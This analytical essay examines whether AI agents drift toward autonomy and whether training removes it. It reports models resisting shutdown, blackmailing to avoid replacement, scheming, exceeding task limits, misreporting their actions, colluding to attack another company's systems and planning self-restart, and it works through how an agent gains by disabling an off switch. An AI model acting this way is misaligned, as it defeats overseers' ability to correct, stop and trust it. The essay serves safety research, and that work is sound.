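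Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a workshop gives more power to an agent that wants to build things, and a library gives more to one that wants to answer questions. Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such an agent could have both the workshop and the library.

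The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that behaviour in training does not determine an agent's goals. A robot trained to paint a barn red might have acquired a preference for bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences could produce the same red barn in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The supplement compares this to humans, who evolved under selection for having offspring but aren't eager to donate to sperm and egg banks.

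So trained goals may be neither random nor what the developer intended. Developers therefore can't rely only on good behaviour in training, but it doesn't follow that unintended goals would usually lead a system to resist shutdown. A robot's preference for smooth arm movements might have no bearing on shutdown unless the robot also planned how to keep moving its arm for years.

### What training selects for

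Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, argues in his essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that people expect AI to be autonomous because every intelligence they knew before it had evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, so an animal's abilities all developed in an unbroken line of ancestors that lived long enough to reproduce. AI training instead selects network settings that do well on tasks, and whether a particular system keeps running isn't part of that objective.

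Many things an organism must do are therefore optional for an AI system. It doesn't have to reproduce, because people can copy it, and it can do useful work without running continuously. Drexler describes a fleet of robots that share what each one learns, so the knowledge lasts even if an individual robot doesn't. He compares AI development with the breeding of domestic animals, in which people select for usefulness, as Belyaev's group selected foxes for tameness.

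Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they want to survive. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and seek power and resources, so the models can imitate this behavior when a situation calls for it. He thinks that these learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than drives around which evolution has organized a whole animal. He also accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on lasting final goals, but says that a system can reason about such goals without acting on them.

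Training for usefulness might indirectly select for persistence. Suppose developers train an agent on tasks that take several days, and every interruption makes it fail. An agent that happens to avoid interruptions will score higher, even if no developer wants it to protect itself. Drexler allows for this, since he lists reinforcement learning in an environment among the ways self-preserving behaviour could arise. He thinks the risk depends on how people build the system and is not a consequence of intelligence.

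Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is heavier for those who think intelligence always brings dangerous autonomy, because they must show this for every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only one way of building capable systems that avoids it. This is a good reply to Morris, whose claim covers all thinking systems. It is less reassuring about the systems companies will build, because customers may pay for agents that work for long periods without supervision. Drexler has a different worry, that systems selected to please people could do great harm by succeeding, as social media has done by holding people's attention.

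### Capable systems without goals

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed that developers could build highly capable systems with no goals, a design they call Scientist AI. According to *Goals Without Authors*, an article from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, developers would train the system's core to estimate whether statements about the world are true. Its objective would not be to please users or reproduce human writing.

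LawZero wants a new design because it thinks agency can arise without anyone intending it. It distinguishes explicit agency, which developers add by running a model in a loop until it finishes a task, from implicit agency, which comes from training. In its account, a language model first learns about pursuing goals by imitating people who have them. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency by training the model to act consistently towards an objective. LawZero cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their agents had mined cryptocurrency on company computers.

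Drexler and LawZero agree that AI systems can acquire human-like drives by imitating text, but they disagree about how easily those drives can be changed. Drexler calls the patterns modifiable, whereas LawZero argues that developers cannot reliably suppress a drive once a system has learned it. If LawZero is right, avoiding the drive in the first place is safer than trying to suppress it later.

A system like Scientist AI, if it worked, would be strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. But someone could still turn it into an agent. Suppose a company asks it how likely each of ten possible actions is to increase profits, and another program carries out the action with the highest probability. Although the system has no goal of its own, the two together behave like an agent pursuing profit. If the action most likely to increase profits were disabling an off switch, the second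 program would disable it.

Training for accuracy might also fail to keep a system from developing goals. The barn-painting argument applies here too, since a system could estimate truth well in training for more than one reason. LawZero thinks a system trained this way would have no reason to seek goals, but says it is still an open question whether the design works in practice.

A system that learns only from data that people give it doesn't face the conflict between exploring and exploiting, because its choices don't determine what it observes. It might face that conflict if its developers let it choose experiments, but it is less clear that this would also make it autonomous.

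### Whether exploring leads to autonomy

Like Thompson's procedure with the box of ball bearings, other bandit algorithms explore without doing anything to avoid being stopped. UCB1, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average payoff, can choose only from a fixed set of arms, and none of them would prevent an operator from switching it off.

Suppose we add such an action to the agent's options. Arms A and B give rewards as before, and a new arm, C, permanently jams the off switch but gives no reward. UCB1 begins by playing every arm once, so it will jam the switch within three rounds, only because it hasn't tried C. After that it will rarely choose C, because it estimates each arm's value only from that arm's own rewards, and C's reward is always zero. Exploration can therefore interfere with human control by accident, even in an agent that has no goal of staying on. This is a good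 reason to restrict what an agent can try, but it isn't autonomy in the sense of acting to keep power.

The two are connected for an agent that plans ahead, because it can use what it learns only if it keeps running. In the earlier two-round problem, one arm always gave a reward of 0.52 and the other had an unknown success rate. An agent that tries the unknown arm first expects 0.593 from the second round, compared with 0.52 if it plays the known arm twice. If shutdown before the second round ends its rewards, the exploring agent therefore loses slightly more from shutdown.

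The chance of shutdown also affects whether the agent should explore. Trying the unknown arm loses 0.02 in the first round and gains about 0.073 in the second, so it is worth doing only if the chance of shutdown between the rounds is below about 73 percent. An agent that expects shutdown may instead exploit what it already knows.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked whether an agent that learns by trial and error would learn to avoid interruptions. In one of their examples, a robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it learns that working outside yields only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to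 avoid interruption by staying indoors, although nobody intended this.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** reward + d × highest estimate among the actions available next;
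- **Sarsa:** reward + d × estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, during which it has to follow other instructions. Q-learning calculates its target using the best available next action, so the action forced by the interruption doesn't affect the target. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its target includes the resulting loss.

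A second example uses a discount factor of 0.5. In one place, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to another place for a reward of 1. It could also get 1 per step there, but at least half the time an operator would interrupt and force it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. With them, moving is worth at most 1.75, so a planner that expects the interruptions stays, and the operator never gets to interrupt it. Sarsa eventually learns to stay too, but Q-learning still learns that moving is better.

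A small change gives Sarsa the same property. When an interruption forces an action, the modified rule, called Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate using the action the agent's own policy would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both end up acting as if no further interruptions would occur.

The proofs that these learners can be safely interrupted depend on exploration. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, or it could fail to discover the best behaviour. If people interrupted the robot every time it went outside, it might never learn what it could earn there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, although the chance of failure can shrink towards zero.

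Besides simple learners, Orseau and Armstrong considered an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but they proved that a version of it would not learn to prevent interruptions. They present this result as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. It shows that, at least in theory, a highly capable agent can be indifferent to interruption if the designer controls how it learns.

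### When an agent can foresee its own shutdown

An agent that includes shutdown in its plans may behave very differently from one that doesn't. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 a round, and after each round there is a 10 percent chance that an operator switches it off for good. The agent can disable the switch, but it earns nothing during the round this takes. The table compares an agent that expects the operator to use the switch with one that plans as if shutdown will never happen.

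| Rounds left | Value of leaving the switch alone if the agent expects shutdown | Value of leaving it alone if the agent assumes no shutdown | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 60.00 | 59.40 |

The agent that expects shutdown leaves the switch alone with five or fewer rounds left and disables it with six or more. It does not value survival for its own sake, and more intelligence would not change what it values. It disables the switch because it wants reward over many rounds, knows that the operator can prevent this, and has a way to stop the operator. The agent that assumes no shutdown never disables the switch, because on that assumption it would lose a round's reward and gain nothing.

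The example extends the idea of ignoring interruptions to a permanent shutdown, which Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover. The proofs apply only when the agent can always return to every situation and the designer decides how interruptions enter the learning process. The second condition may not hold for an agent that learns about off switches from human writing and makes its own plans.

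An agent that doesn't account for shutdown can also be less useful. If its operator switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should save its work beforehand, but it has no reason to do so if it assumes it will never be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong want such an agent to plan for the interruption without resisting it, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe to interrupt. Developers mostly use such methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

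## Whether tendencies toward autonomy can be trained out of AI models

If autonomy is only a means to an end, or a habit that models pick up from text and training, developers may be able to remove it without making the model less intelligent. Several groups have tried to remove such behaviour from language models. To judge whether they succeeded, we need to know where the behaviour came from, whether training made it rarer, and whether it stayed rare in unfamiliar situations and after further training.

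Researchers can't observe autonomy directly, so they count particular acts, such as disabling a shutdown program, hiding an action from the user or going beyond the limits of a task. These acts are imperfect signs of autonomy. Breaking a rule to finish a job can be dangerous, but a model that does so is still pursuing the user's goal rather than one of its own.

### Shutdown tests and conflicting instructions

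In 2025, Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a program to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

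These models had two conflicting instructions, because shutting down would stop them from finishing the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that this conflict caused the resistance. They ran a similar test on three models and made the instructions clearer. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared once the instructions said that shutdown took priority and that the models should allow it by continuing to ask for problems. The models also complied when the message said that a more capable system would replace them. In another version, the request to shut down came only after the last problem, and all three models complied every time, although a model that valued its own survival should have resisted there too.

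This is good evidence that the models in the maths test were mostly trying to finish their task, but weaker evidence that they have no tendency to protect themselves. A model can work out that staying on would help it finish and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals predicts resistance when shutdown would block a goal, which is what happened. Users also can't write instructions in advance for every conflict that might come up.

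Another experiment fits the DeepMind explanation less well. Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a later version, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the only threat was replacement. The experimenters could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion about the scenario.

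Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from this. Thorstad's reasons are that nobody would have come to harm in Palisade's test, that it was a single study of a single task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance only in the versions where the user told the models to comply. Without that instruction, models from two companies resisted about nine times out of ten.

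Later tests also weaken the objection that the result comes from one study. The Israeli news site ynet, in *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*, reports that the Chinese company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In 39 percent of tests, the model disabled the program meant to shut it down after a warning, but it did so in only 2 percent when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's motivation to finish its work could override its caution. DeepSeek then commissioned another company, Concordia AI, to test the larger V4 Pro. Concordia found that the model had only limited abilities to deceive and to copy itself, but that it resisted shutdown in some cases.

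### What models learn from text about AI

The conflict between instructions explains when these models resist, but not why they sometimes try to finish a task instead of letting someone stop them. Drexler attributes this to language models imitating the people whose writing they learned from. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California similarly suggested that models that act to protect other models from shutdown might have learned to do so from human data, which shows people protecting their loved ones and even strangers.

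Testing this explanation directly requires changing a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. These systems behaved well in the documents for one version and badly in those for the other.

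The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with two possible answers. One answer was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users wanted, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers had written the artificial documents to match about two-thirds of the questions, and they used the rest to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

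| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would be misaligned half the time, so the 51 percent in the third row may not reflect a tendency either way. The extra documents about bad behaviour had no effect on the other questions. The best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is in the first two rows, where the model trained on little of it gave fewer misaligned answers.

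The last row shows that models can learn good behaviour from text, including in situations the documents didn't cover. This supports Drexler's view that such patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives. But Tice and colleagues measured answers to questions, and a small model that picks the right answer might act differently if it had tools and a long task. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

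Their results also bear on Morris's claim that a system can't lose its autonomy and remain intelligent. After later training turned each model into an assistant, the versions that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. That is a real loss, but the models were still intelligent. The evidence would be more convincing if the models had been capable of much autonomous action to begin with.

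### Training against hidden actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to scheme. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal that the developers or users don't share. The researchers couldn't measure secret goals, so they counted covert actions, in which a model hides something relevant from the people it works for.

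Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written rules against scheming and reviews them before it acts. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the smaller o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. A few serious failures remained.

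However, the models also became more likely to recognise that they were in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an evaluation may still have the tendencies that training was meant to remove.

Greater awareness of being tested could explain the whole improvement only if o3 recognised nearly every test, but it could explain part of the improvement at much lower levels. Suppose that training changed only o3's behaviour in tests it recognised, so that it never acted covertly in those but still did so in 13 percent of the others. It would then have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4 percent. If it recognised half of them, the rate would fall only to 6.5 percent.

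Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* reports a smaller improvement in scenarios that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell by only about half. This may be because the models recognised these scenarios as tests less often, or because the rules they had learned applied less clearly to ordinary conversations. The figures for covert actions and for deception also measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the larger improvement was false.

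### Whether the change lasts

An earlier experiment gave reason for pessimism. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models, which they called "sleeper agents", to behave harmfully only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Ordinary safety training then failed to remove the behaviour.

Hubinger's group showed that safety training can fail, but it tested models that had been set up to resist training. OpenAI and Apollo later tested models that had been neither told nor trained to resist. In a talk on the later work, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the speaker draws this contrast and calls the OpenAI and Apollo case the easy one. Success there shows that training can reduce a tendency that nobody has tried to protect, but not that it would work on a model that had come to protect its own goals.

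The models that Tice and colleagues trained provide some evidence about how long a tendency lasts when nothing is done to preserve it. All four versions went through the same later training as assistants, which included examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI. What that version learned from the documents had therefore lasted through the later training.

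The bad behaviour was less durable. The model that had read about badly behaved AI ended up giving fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, some other ways of adding the bad documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

Good tendencies can also fade with later training. The best of the four versions gave slightly more misaligned answers afterward than before. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about power or deception. Training on text about well-behaved AI also did not protect the models from a known problem, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

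None of this later training used the kind of reinforcement learning that companies now use to improve reasoning. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning of this kind might reward the behaviour that safety training is meant to remove.

### Automated searches for better training

Safety training has also improved because AI systems can now search for better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and power seeking. They defined power seeking as taking harmful actions, or secretly acquiring things, for an advantage the model didn't need.

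Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, and got back a score on several tests. It then tried to do better. The score for one test was

(result after training − result before) / (best possible result − result before).

A model that improved from 60 to 80 percent good behaviour would score 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean across tests, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on three tests and ignoring a fourth.

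For all ten behaviours, the agents found methods that also worked on a test they had never seen. The methods generally reduced the behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results from searching with only one test did not carry over to others, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

Most of this work used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which can do little on their own. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. The early version had already received some training on good behaviour before the agent began.

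The audit also showed that methods with similar scores on the usual tests can have quite different effects in open conversation. When Chen and colleagues required agents to find more unusual methods for reducing power seeking, the resulting method scored at least as well on the usual tests and much better in the audit. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, an unusual method also scored at least as well on the usual tests but did worse in the audit.

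Using automated researchers at all also carries a risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. This can happen even if the automated researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that standard tests can measure, which reduces the danger but leaves out any behaviour that lacks a good test.

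They also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This may be the most important question for autonomy, since the companies' newest agents learn to work for long periods by being rewarded for results.

### Three reasons why the behaviour might remain

Developers have had better training methods since 2025, yet some of their newest models still go beyond what users allow. At least three explanations are possible, and each would lead us to expect something different.

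| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| The tendency is deep | It returns after further training, even if nothing in that training rewards it |
| Training keeps rewarding it | It returns after training that rewards it, but not after other training |
| The tests don't measure it | It is rare in tests and common in real use, even before any further training |

A cook who keeps oversalting the soup might have a poor sense of taste, might have customers who praise salty food, or might never have stopped on days when nobody checked. Retraining the cook might help in the first case, but not in the other two.

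### Models that reward has made more persistent

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 fits the explanation that training rewards the behaviour. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to stopping early, which OpenAI calls laziness. But it was also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside services when this could be unsafe, and less reliable in explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

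Rewards could train an agent to break its limits. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for each task it finishes. It finishes 80 percent of its tasks if it always stays within its limits, and 90 percent if it ignores them when they get in the way. It loses 1 whenever it breaks a limit and the grader notices, which happens in a share p of all tasks. Breaking the limits then earns 0.9 − p per task on average, which is more than 0.8 whenever p is below 10 percent. In that case, training will make the agent break its limits more often. Honest reports make violations easier for the grader to notice, so the same training can also favour misleading reports.

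This could explain why Astra got worse in both respects at once, but OpenAI has not established the cause, though it said it would investigate. The same result could occur if the new model faced more obstacles because it got further with each task.

More information about motives comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, although nobody had intended this.

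METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could get a passing score. The attack was therefore a kind of exploration and doesn't look like an attempt to survive or to gain power for its own sake. However, the agents went ahead despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned task.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. The agents may have learned to cooperate in general or expected to benefit from what the group learned. METR's investigators could not determine where the tendency came from because their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and warned that these readers were often unreliable.

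The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour. Comparing models from just before and just after a run would test this directly. If the earlier models rarely broke limits, the later ones often did, and the run rewarded results obtained by breaking them, the rewards would be the likely cause.

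### Behaviour that clear instructions don't stop

A clear enough instruction almost always worked in the shutdown tests, but not in all recent tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the basis for GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's usual safeguards turned off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

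In some runs the model attacked targets outside its task even though its instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it recognised that an action was off limits but took it anyway because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Unclear instructions can't explain these cases. A deep tendency toward autonomy could explain them, but so could training that rewards results, since a model that has often succeeded by finding excuses may learn to find more of them.

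OpenAI disclosed a milder case in October 2026. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an internal model that was working as a researcher's assistant when it read that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging to restart itself but decided against it. Instead, it left notes for a successor, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to the new system.

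Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misaligned behaviour, but he thought a model that plans for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. The model's actions fit both a conscientious assistant whose work is about to be interrupted and a system that wanted to keep running. In its favour, it asked for help openly and gave up the plan that would have bypassed the researcher. One case can't show whether it would still give up that plan if the researcher refused to help.

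### When the test itself is the problem

The UK institute also warned that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. A model that knows this may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions will have no real effects.

An experiment published in November 2026 suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it knows that a situation is simulated. Researchers let five models control a simulated robot that had to deliver a parcel and happened to carry a gun. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 shot a man who was attacking a warehouse worker in 7 out of 10 runs when its instructions mentioned only the delivery, but in 1 out of 10 when they also said that the events were simulated. With only ten runs of each kind, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Because the model was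 less violent when it knew the events were simulated, a test that it recognised would have made it look safer than it was.

In three runs of the same experiment, GPT-5.6 removed the limits on its own movements when it met someone painting graffiti. This looks more like autonomy than the behaviour in the maths test does, because the model's task of delivering a parcel gave it no reason to remove them. However, it may have been trying to do something about the graffiti.

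Better tests of the three explanations would follow the same model through training. Suppose developers reduce a model's rate of disabling a shutdown program from 39 to 2 percent, then train one copy on problems where interruptions lower its score and another on similar problems without interruptions. If the rate rises in both copies, the tendency is probably deep. If it rises only in the first, the rewards are probably responsible. The developers would also have to measure the rate in ordinary use before this further training, because a model that had only learned to recognise the test would still disable shutdown programs outside it.
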